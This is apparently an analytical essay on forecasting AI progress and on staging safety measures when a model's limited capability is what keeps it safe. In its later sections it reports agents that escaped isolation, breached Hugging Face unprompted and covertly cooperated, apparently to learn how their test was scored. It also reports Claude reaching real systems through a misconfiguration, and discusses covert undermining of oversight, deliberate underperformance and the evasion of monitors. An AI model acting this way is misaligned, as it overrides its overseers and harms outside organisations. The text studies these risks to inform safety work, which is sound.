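Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan helped lead the study in which experts rejected two papers by research agents. Their AI as Normal Technology essay about it lists things that could slow AI progress further: a shortage of computing power, the need for data from real-world experiments, and limits that people haven't recognised "because they are not currently blocking progress". They give two past examples of unrecognised limits. People didn't see how much high-quality training environments (practice tasks on which a model gets feedback)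 would matter until these proved useful for getting models to work longer on an answer. Companies also didn't realise how much energy infrastructure they would need until they began investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim to know how many such limits remain. They expect better AI to speed up AI research dramatically if the rest are easy to remove. If many hard ones remain, then by Amdahl's law even a hundredfold speed-up in part of the work would speed up the whole only a little.

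Ethan Mollick, writing in One Useful Thing in December 2025, emphasises that a single weakness can hide an AI system's strengths. The weakness can make it seem that AI will never manage a task, and when a company fixes it, the whole system jumps forward. His example is slide decks. For over a year, models had been able to summarise a book and decide what belonged on each slide, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw each slide as a single picture, which let Google's NotebookLM software make decks in almost any style. Mollick advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks, and expects little warning before the next bottleneck is removed.

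These two views are compatible because a fix can unlock a hidden strength and then expose a hidden limit. For example, users couldn't edit the new slides because each one was a picture.

Trend forecasters start from a measured rate of progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a company will have an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He also estimates that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

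Adding two years for undiscovered limits would more than double that forecast. The trend forecasters reply that developers found and removed many limits while the trend was forming, so the five-month figure already includes the time this took. Brendan Halstead, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, thinks "epistemics and alignment" (roughly, how well a model judges evidence and how far people can trust it) may be the last obstacle to an automated coder. But he says this should "already be priced into the uplift trend", because such faults have been reducing the speed-up all along.

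### When a trend includes the next limit

Halstead also says his own argument could fail if trustworthiness and technical skill are complements, so that neither can make up for the other, and trustworthiness improves more slowly. In that case, the trend will slow once trustworthiness becomes the scarcer of the two.

Suppose output is the harmonic mean of skill, which starts at 1 and doubles every year, and trustworthiness, which starts at 16 and doubles every three years. Output grows by 93%, 90% and 85% in the first three years, which looks like a fairly steady trend. A forecaster who extends it for another five years will predict about 310, but the true figure is 145. Limited trustworthiness reduced output from the beginning, as Halstead says, but only by 6% at the start and 20% after three years. By year eight it reduces output by 72%.

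Some forecasters extend a trend without knowing what drives it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that the median guess for how long such a trend will continue should be the time since it last changed. This assumes the present is a random moment in the trend's life. The chance that the trend lasts at least another x times its current age is then 1/(1 + x), so a six-year-old trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least six more years and a 25% chance of lasting at least eighteen more.

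*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects that anyone who extended a booming company's growth in this way would conclude that the company will one day take over the world economy. Whether growth continues depends on its causes, which the chart doesn't show. This objection is stronger against extending a line indefinitely than against Astral Codex Ten's rule, which gives the trend an even chance of breaking sooner.

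### A small model of the delay

Suppose developers are about to fix a known limit. Each fix, including this one, has probability q of uncovering another limit that takes six months to remove. The expected number of further limits is q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q), so the expected delay is 6q/(1 − q) months. That is 6 months if q is 0.5 and 24 months if q is 0.8.

The actual delay could be very different from this average. At q = 0.8, there is a 20% chance of no delay and an 11% chance of a delay of five years or more. The median delay is 18 months.

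The formula assumes that developers discover and fix the limits one at a time. If they could expose all the hidden limits at the start, and had enough people to fix them in parallel, the delay would be six months if there were any limits and zero if there were none, so the average delay would be 6q months. Fixes could also get faster, perhaps because better AI helps with them. If each fix took half as long as the one before, the average delay would be 6q/(1 − q/2) months.

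| q | Found and fixed one at a time | All found at the start and fixed in parallel | Each fix takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 0.8 | 24 months | 4.8 months | 8 months |
| 0.9 | 54 months | 5.4 months | 9.8 months |

Searching early for limits is therefore most valuable when there are many to find. Fixes could also get slower. If q is 0.8 and each fix takes 25% longer than the last, the average delay is infinite, even though any particular chain of limits eventually ends.

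A forecaster who starts from a trend should add only the delay that the trend doesn't already include. If q was 0.5 while the trend was forming and is 0.8 for the next stretch of progress, the forecaster should add 18 months, not 24. If q hasn't changed, the forecaster should add nothing, and if it has fallen, the trend is too slow.

Estimating q is difficult. Suppose a forecaster has records of ten fixes, and seven of them exposed another limit. The estimate is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.93, which corresponds to an average delay of three months to seven years. The records may also be biased. Historians prefer to write about fixes that led to new trouble, which makes q look too high. A recently improved system may not yet have reached its next limit, which makes q look too low. The estimate also depends on how the forecaster counts limits. For example, the five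 kinds of failure that Kirgis and colleagues found in research agents could be five limits or one general lack of judgment.

### What happened to limits that people predicted

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, August 2024) reports interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. They named five obstacles to automating their work: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on tasks such as coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

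For AI research, the eight people correctly predicted that AI would manage engineering before open-ended work. By July 2026, agents could do the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' study but failed at the open-ended parts. Two of the eight had objected in 2024 that tests of well-defined engineering tasks would miss open-ended work.

They were less accurate about timing. The two most optimistic participants thought that in five years agents would carry out experiments from a written description, but agents were doing so within two. Another participant called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound, but Kokotajlo estimates a 100% gain for coding in 2026. Other estimates for coding range from 4–20% in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low, to 300% in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Coding is only part of a researcher's work, so the prediction may have missed by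 less than these figures suggest.

In 2025, Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* described several possible futures, including one in which progress continued for a year or two and then levelled off, perhaps because training data, computing power or money ran out, or because the technology reached a hard limit of its own. AI's results in mathematics in late 2026 show no sign of levelling off, but data may still have become scarcer while developers found substitutes or made faster progress elsewhere. Eli Lifland, another AI Futures forecaster, still gives data as a reason to expect slightly slower progress, especially if training data written by AI proves hard to rely on.

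Long tasks were a third predicted obstacle. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast used METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks of about six weeks. Lifland estimated ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. By 2026, the AI Futures Project was giving more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it was unclear whether any finite task length would be enough. Forecasters can't tell when AI has overcome this limit without knowing what task length, if any, is sufficient.

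Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 88%, but it reached 81%. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Lowering both forecasts to allow for hidden limits would have made the first more accurate and the second less accurate.

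The AI Futures Project's earlier model gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030 as his own median to allow for unknown problems. In 2026 he wrote that the later date looked more accurate, though neither date has arrived, so his judgment is still untested. Part of the correction came from fixing mistakes in the model. A revision in May 2025 moved the model's median to March 2030, mainly because it handled diminishing returns to research better, not because of a newly discovered obstacle to AI. The group now estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

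### Mathematics and medicine

AI progress in mathematics quickly passed expected limits. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

The older record would have been a very poor guide to this. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about 21 of 100 problems in 34 years, which is consistent with djbinder's count for 1992 to 2025. In six months they would settle only about a third of one problem, and the actual number was about 90 times as high.

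A forecaster would have done better to follow AI's own progress in mathematics. A few years earlier, people were mocking the best models for failing to multiply reliably, and by mid-2025 two companies' models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. So the argument that a trend already includes earlier limits depends on choosing the right trend. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolating past results works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree but badly for tasks it can't yet do, and that a forecaster who relies on this method alone will therefore greatly underestimate progress.

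Owen's researchers named novelty as one of the obstacles. djbinder found that counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching hard enough, made up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also reports a share of about a fifth among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' responses. Tim Santens had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems.

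Some limits remain even here. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly nine in ten attempts led to no released result. Those failures, unlike the list of successes, may contain good evidence about the next limit.

Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives four reasons AI's abilities may stay uneven, and they help explain why AI improved so fast at mathematics. AI improves faster where answers are easy to check, where the relevant background fits into text a model can read, where nobody is trying to trick the model, and where the work isn't physical. Mathematics fits all four conditions well. For example, a computer can check a formal proof, and the work needs no laboratory.

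People have already suggested what might limit mathematics next. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects practical uses to follow if and when mathematicians understand the new ideas, unless they leave understanding them to AI as well. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that good open problems could become scarce. He adds that researchers may stop sharing promising directions if even a rumour of their work leads others to aim AI at it, which would be a created bottleneck.

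Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies, in two days. This would normally have taken about 12 work-years. The AI couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These problems caused less than 1% of the errors, but Mollick argues that they still prevent full automation. With an email account, the AI could request the data, but it would still depend on the researchers to reply.

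New drugs need clinical trials and official approval, which take much longer. Suppose discovering a drug takes 3 years and testing and approving it takes 9. Making discovery ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 years to 9.3. Hidden limits also cause longer delays at this stage. If an unexpected side effect sends developers back for another three years, the average delay at q = 0.5 is three years instead of six months. Better AI might lower q by rejecting more bad candidates before the trials, but it can't make a side effect that develops slowly appear sooner.

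Physical work also varies in how easily robots can do it. Toner points out that robots can already mix and test some new materials, while her husband's chemistry research involves building parts, finding out why they don't quite work and building others. A forecast for "science" as a whole would average over fields that may speed up at very different times.

### Listing the gaps between benchmarks and real work

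Lifland and Jurkovic also tried to list the remaining obstacles directly. They first estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. They then estimated how many more months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to reach a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the supplement, made its own estimates. The table gives the medians in months.

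| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The last row makes up 13% of the total for Lifland, 9% for Jurkovic and 20% for FutureSearch. Lifland's median of 5.5 months understates his allowance, because the distribution he used has an 80% interval of 1 to 30 months and a mean of about 13 months. In the delay model, q = 0.69 gives the same mean and a median of 6 months, so his allowance is roughly equivalent to a 69% chance that each fix uncovers another six-month limit.

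Adding up the rows assumes that developers close the gaps one after another. Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone as harder than the one before to make this true by definition. They gave some later gaps only a month or two because they expected earlier work to have mostly closed them. The total would be too high if the gaps closed together for some other reason, and too low if work on one gap helped less with the next than they assumed.

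Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, explains why FutureSearch expected a longer wait. The largest disagreement was over work without outside feedback, where the agent has no test to check whether it is on the right track. FutureSearch also allowed ten months more than the others for unforeseen difficulties. It considered the most likely of these to be communication among agents, such as deciding who does which part and how to combine the results. Studies in 2026 found problems in both areas. Research agents abandoned promising ideas when they had to judge their own progress, and agents in teams left the checking to each other. These studies didn't measure how many months either problem would add, so they support FutureSearch's choice of obstacles more than its dates.

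A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that lists of this kind have a poor record, because people discover more gaps once AI has passed the original ones. The critic also objects that the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas. One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied that superhuman coding doesn't much depend on that ability, and that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. But the forecaster accepted the historical warning, since people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. The row for unlisted gaps addresses the criticism in principle, but its size is a guess.

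METR's 2026 work suggests a way to find some gaps without waiting for a better model. METR gave agents more money and looked for the point where they stopped being good value. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It let agents spend up to $10,000 over five days.

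GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvement that survived repeated testing, while Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR calculated the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would have done as well as the agent, as $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Above that budget, people would have achieved more for the same money. A test that stopped at $1,000 would not have shown Opus 4.8 falling behind. The larger budget also showed that agents mostly adjusted settings when they ran short of ideas. The horizons are uncertain because they depend on the assumed cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, the horizon is $120 if a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work, and $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

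METR compares such agents to apple-pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach, but picking from the higher branches requires a more capable model. Progress on any one problem would then come in jumps, as Mollick expects. Average progress across many problems, with frequent new models, could still look like the trend forecasters' smooth curve.

### Making a forecast that allows for hidden limits

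A forecaster can begin by naming the limit they expect next, with a date and a test that could prove the prediction wrong. One such prediction is that at the end of 2027, experts who reject AI agents' research papers will still blame poor judgment more often than technical errors. Forecasters should also record the limits they named that never appeared.

Forecasts of AI progress need to state how much weight they give to limits that nobody has listed. In the AI Futures model, the chance of an automated coder was 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly because of unknown problems. The next stage runs from an automated coder to an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. Halstead gave a 25% chance that this stage would last at least six months because of unknown steps that developers would have to complete in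 sequence. He had in mind a recent example, the time needed to retrain models with new methods, which the group's model had until then left out.

These weights are judgments, but old lists could help forecasters set them. Suppose a list from 2024 contained eight of the ten obstacles that developers met over the next two years, or four listed obstacles for every unlisted one. A forecaster who expected the same ratio for a new list, and thought each unlisted obstacle would take about as long to fix as a listed one, would add 25% to the time estimated for the listed obstacles.

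Forecasters should revise the weights when a limit is removed. The AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts every quarter, and in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the delay model, suppose a forecaster thinks q, the chance that a fix uncovers another limit, is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8, which gives an average delay of 15 months. If the next fix uncovers another limit, the probability that q is 0.8 rises to 62%, and the expected delay after that limit is fixed becomes 17 months. If the fix uncovers nothing, the probability falls to 29%, and the forecaster should expect a delay of about 11 months in the next similar project. All these delays shrink by two-thirds if fixes start to take two months instead of six.

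## Staging safety measures when limited capability provides the protection

Developers may learn of a weakness in a safeguard only when a model gets past it, whereas forecasters who overlook a hidden limit can correct their predicted date at the next update. Developers therefore have to decide which safety measures must be in place before AI reaches each level of capability, a decision known as staging. This is hard because much of the protection so far has come from what models can't do.

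### The inability argument

An inability argument is a case that an AI system is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody tries to stop it. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described it as one of four ways to argue that a model is safe. The second is that the model could cause a catastrophe, but controls such as monitoring and restricted access would prevent it. The third is that the model could get past the controls, but its developers have good reason to trust it not to cause harm. In the fourth, the developers defer to other AI systems that have proved to be reliable advisers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability and to need the other arguments as models improved.

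The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* shows how a developer can argue that a model isn't capable enough to add to the danger from hacking. The developer first lists ways the model could add to that danger, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a person without technical training might use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then concentrates on the easiest of these attacks, because a model that can't manage the easiest very probably can't manage a harder one. Next, the developer chooses practice hacking exercises to stand in for each attack, and justifies the choice with expert opinion or with tests on people. Finally, testers run the model on the exercises and explain why the results are trustworthy, for example by describing how they guarded against deliberate underperformance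 by the model.

Inferring that a model will fail hard attacks because it fails easy ones assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for AI as for people. In CORE-Bench, trouble installing software could hide how well an agent read figures. A model might similarly fail the easiest attack because of one awkward tool and still be able to do most of a harder one. Even careful elicitation can miss an ability, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than it seems.

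AISI accepts that confidence in the argument should fall as a model's scores approach the level that would count as dangerous, because small errors in the tests or the threshold could then change the conclusion. It also expects later arguments to still depend partly on what a model can't do. For example, a developer who relies on filters to stop criminals from misusing a model still has to argue that the model can't cause the harm on its own initiative.

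When OpenAI's o1 was a leading model, the Transformer article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrusted AI, predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". His prediction was too early for at least one important kind of risk. In 2026, METR still relied mainly on limited capability when it judged whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions.

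### A clean record with a weak model

Suppose an AI agent tries to do something harmful 100 times. An attempt causes harm only if the agent is skilled enough to succeed and the company's monitor fails to stop it. The table shows the expected number of harmful outcomes with a bad monitor and with a good one.

| Share of attempts the monitor stops | Agent skilled enough 1 time in 1,000 | Agent skilled enough 1 time in 2 |
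|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 25 |
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.5 |

With the weak agent, the company has a 95% chance of seeing no harm if its monitor is bad and a 99.9% chance if its monitor is good. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence of whether the monitor is good. The difference becomes obvious only with the stronger agent, after 25 harmful outcomes have occurred.

The company could instead count how many attempts the monitor catches. This is better evidence, because the monitor faces every attempt, not only the skilled ones. But clumsy attempts are probably easier to catch, so a high catch rate against a weak agent may fall as the agent becomes more capable. Relying on that rate would repeat the mistake of the tester who measured a step's success rate only on easy tasks.

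A protection can be missing without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic had recently disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The gap affected screening for known chemical and biological weapons, and nothing that happened during those months alerted the company.

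One way to test a monitor harder is to have a skilled person play the part of the AI. METR reported in June 2026 that a researcher who did this inside Anthropic got past the company's monitors with modest effort, but that current models would find it very hard because the monitors would also see their planning. METR therefore found a masked weakness in the monitors without waiting for a stronger model.

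### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including some it used only internally. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the company's previous rating. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for example by tampering with the results of safety research.

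Much of Anthropic's reasoning depends on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs that staff or monitors would find. Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment in its models, which is good evidence that there is none if the models couldn't hide it, but much weaker evidence if they could.

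The company has a second line of defence in case some models are misaligned. It argues that a model would probably have to try more than once, that some attempts would be monitored, that the monitors would flag at least one, and that staff would then step in. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of detection, the chance of at least one detection in ten attempts is 97%. For a more capable model that needs only two attempts, the chance is 51%, and if its greater skill also cuts the chance of detection to 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one detection falls to 19%.

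Repetition also helps less if the attempts aren't independent. The 30% figure could mean that monitors always catch three methods in ten and never catch the other seven. A model that kept using one of those seven could try a hundred times without being caught. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the risks that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that the relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

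Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

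METR and Anthropic therefore agree about the July models but would have different reasons to worry about the next ones. A somewhat stronger model would probably still be fairly safe with the same safeguards if good safeguards had kept the risk low. But if the risk was low because of limited capability, the rating no longer holds once capability rises, and nobody can apply it to a new model without testing that model's abilities again.

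METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR didn't test the safeguards as part of it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. Its feedback led to minor changes, mostly to wording, and METR kept all its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced closer access for independent evaluators, and METR says this arrangement will govern future work. That should produce better evidence, but it doesn't address the finding that limited capability provided most of the protection.

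Reliance on inability can extend to the tests used to assess a model. Anthropic's earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 drew on an alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour. The company defended those tests by separately claiming that the model was unable to undermine them, partly because it had limited reliability on complex tasks. When METR reviewed the report in March 2026, its main doubt was whether the assessment was sensitive enough. A rise in capability could remove two protections at once, because the model would be better able both to cause harm and to fool the tests meant to detect bad intentions.

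### Sixteen people and a saturated test

An inability argument depends on an upper limit on what a model can do, and such limits are becoming hard to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't close to replacing researchers. But the model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could show only a lower limit on its ability.

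Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest probability available was "Unlikely", which meant below 50%. Even if all 16 people chose it, the risk could be anywhere from nearly zero to 49%, a range far too wide to support calling the risk "very low".

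Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but the original report counted this as a "no", and METR asked for a correction. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it read only summaries of these exchanges. It also noted that the survey's opening lines described it as a way to help rule the capability in or out, and that people who gave the convenient answer received no follow-up.

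The reviewers also objected to the threshold. AI might speed up research enormously by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction. By July 2026 the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could already do the engineering without help but lacked judgment. Proof that AI can't replace a whole researcher doesn't establish a limit on how much it adds to a team whose people supply that judgment.

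METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested this, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. This argument also relies on an absence of reported problems, but it is stronger than one based on a safeguard's clean record. Thousands of customers were testing the model's research abilities heavily by trying to get as much work as possible out of it, while hardly anyone tests a safeguard that hard.

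The same approach worked less well for later models. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model chose poor measures of success on an open-ended task. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

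Also in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

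### Novices in a biology laboratory

When people misuse a model, their own limits matter as well as the model's. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were given tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Between June and August 2025, 77 randomly chosen participants had help from leading AI models, and the other 76 had only the internet. The researchers fixed their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

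Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped, but with so few successes it isn't strong evidence against a benefit. The 95% interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from about 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group.

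Most people in both groups managed to grow cells (69% with AI and 55% with the internet), so that task was not the main obstacle. At least 49 of the 53 people who grew cells with AI help must have failed some other core task. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

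One would expect this if several steps have to go right and advice helps with only some of them. Novices may have known what to do next but lacked the manual skill to do it, or they may not have recognised that something had gone wrong. In either case, the final result would not show an improvement in their knowledge. Hong and colleagues could have tested whether manual skill was the limit by having an experienced technician carry out whatever the novices decided to do. For safety reasons, such a study would have to use harmless materials and keep its detailed findings private.

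The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn many novices into competent laboratory workers over one summer. It is much weaker evidence about the models' effect on trained biologists. They already have the manual skill that novices lack, so advice on a difficult step could make the difference between failure and success. But they may also gain nothing, because they may already know what the model tells them.

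The result also can't simply be extended to stronger models. A better model that still gives only written advice might change little if the limit was manual skill, but a lot if the limit was knowing how to recover from mistakes. There are signs that the position has changed since. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company has very strong biological safeguards because it has "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much AI helps people with such work (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He also mentions that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

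### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' full hacking ability with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got past controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how this cooperation came to light after the attack.

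The breach may have been a masked bottleneck, with isolation that had always been weak and earlier agents that were not good enough to get out. OpenAI's account is consistent with that, since it describes controls that existed and did not hold. But none of these accounts compares the agents with older models in the same environment, so at least two other explanations remain possible. The usual safeguards might have stopped the agents if OpenAI hadn't reduced them for the test. Running so many agents at once may also have made possible something that no single agent could have done. In either case, part of the weakness would have been newly created rather than previously hidden.

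OpenAI could separate these explanations by rebuilding the environment with no connection to any real system. It could then run an older model and a newer one there, each alone and in groups, with normal and with reduced safeguards. If the older model stayed inside under all four conditions and the newer one got out even when alone and with normal safeguards, greater capability would be the best explanation. That would mean the isolation had always been weak, and the older model's limited capability had hidden the weakness.

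Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that look similar but have a different cause, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Because the isolation was missing, a model didn't have to be unusually capable to get out, but it did have to be capable enough to do something noticeable afterwards. A weaker model might have run in the same set-up for months without revealing the mistake.

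The gap in Anthropic's monitoring took longer to find. The company first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents. It then discovered that the search had missed a group of records, and in August it found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The evidence of the January incident had been in the company's files for about seven months. A search that covered all the places where an incident could happen would have exposed the gap without a stronger model.

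### Acting when a model crosses a threshold

Most companies' policies tie safety measures to levels of capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that has reached a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level during development, OpenAI also requires safeguards for the development itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that companies' policies share, including a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

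This rule has several advantages. It directs effort to dangers found in testing, so engineers can design safeguards around what a real model does. It also lets developers release harmless models without expensive protections, and gives outsiders a fairly definite promise to check. When abilities grow slowly and tests measure them well, waiting until the threshold to add protections may not reduce safety at all.

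Staging safety measures works only if someone notices when a model crosses the threshold. METR thinks Anthropic's July models may have passed an early warning threshold while the company's official position was that they hadn't, and the relevant tests had already stopped being informative. A safeguard that takes months to build will also be late if work on it begins only when a model needs it. And rules about release don't protect against a model that can already cause trouble inside the company.

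A company can use a trigger that is easier to observe, such as computing power. A developer knows how much it has used without testing the model. Unlike OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its *Frontier Governance Framework* has rules that depend on specific amounts of computing power. OpenAI wrote the latter partly to meet legal requirements such as the European Union's. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Switching to a better scaffold nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench without any extra training.

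### Keeping a margin

Developers can allow for slow work and imperfect tests by starting on safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. A company that tests its models every three months and takes four months to build a safeguard needs seven months' warning. In METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks that AI could complete doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the company has to start building when its model can handle tasks half as long as the dangerous ones. If its tests bring out only half of the task length the model can handle, it has to start when the measured length is a quarter of the dangerous length. If progress is also twice as fast, it has to start at an eighth.

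Early warning thresholds put this into practice. They leave a margin, so a late or slightly wrong test isn't a disaster. METR could accept that Anthropic had perhaps crossed one and still judge the catastrophic risk to be low. But these thresholds are useful only if crossing one leads to action.

A company that leaves a margin spends time on protections before anyone needs them. In the example, if the tests had been accurate, a company that began at a quarter of the dangerous level would have started 14 months ahead when seven would have been enough. Commercial rivals may not do the same. Mowshowitz reports a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

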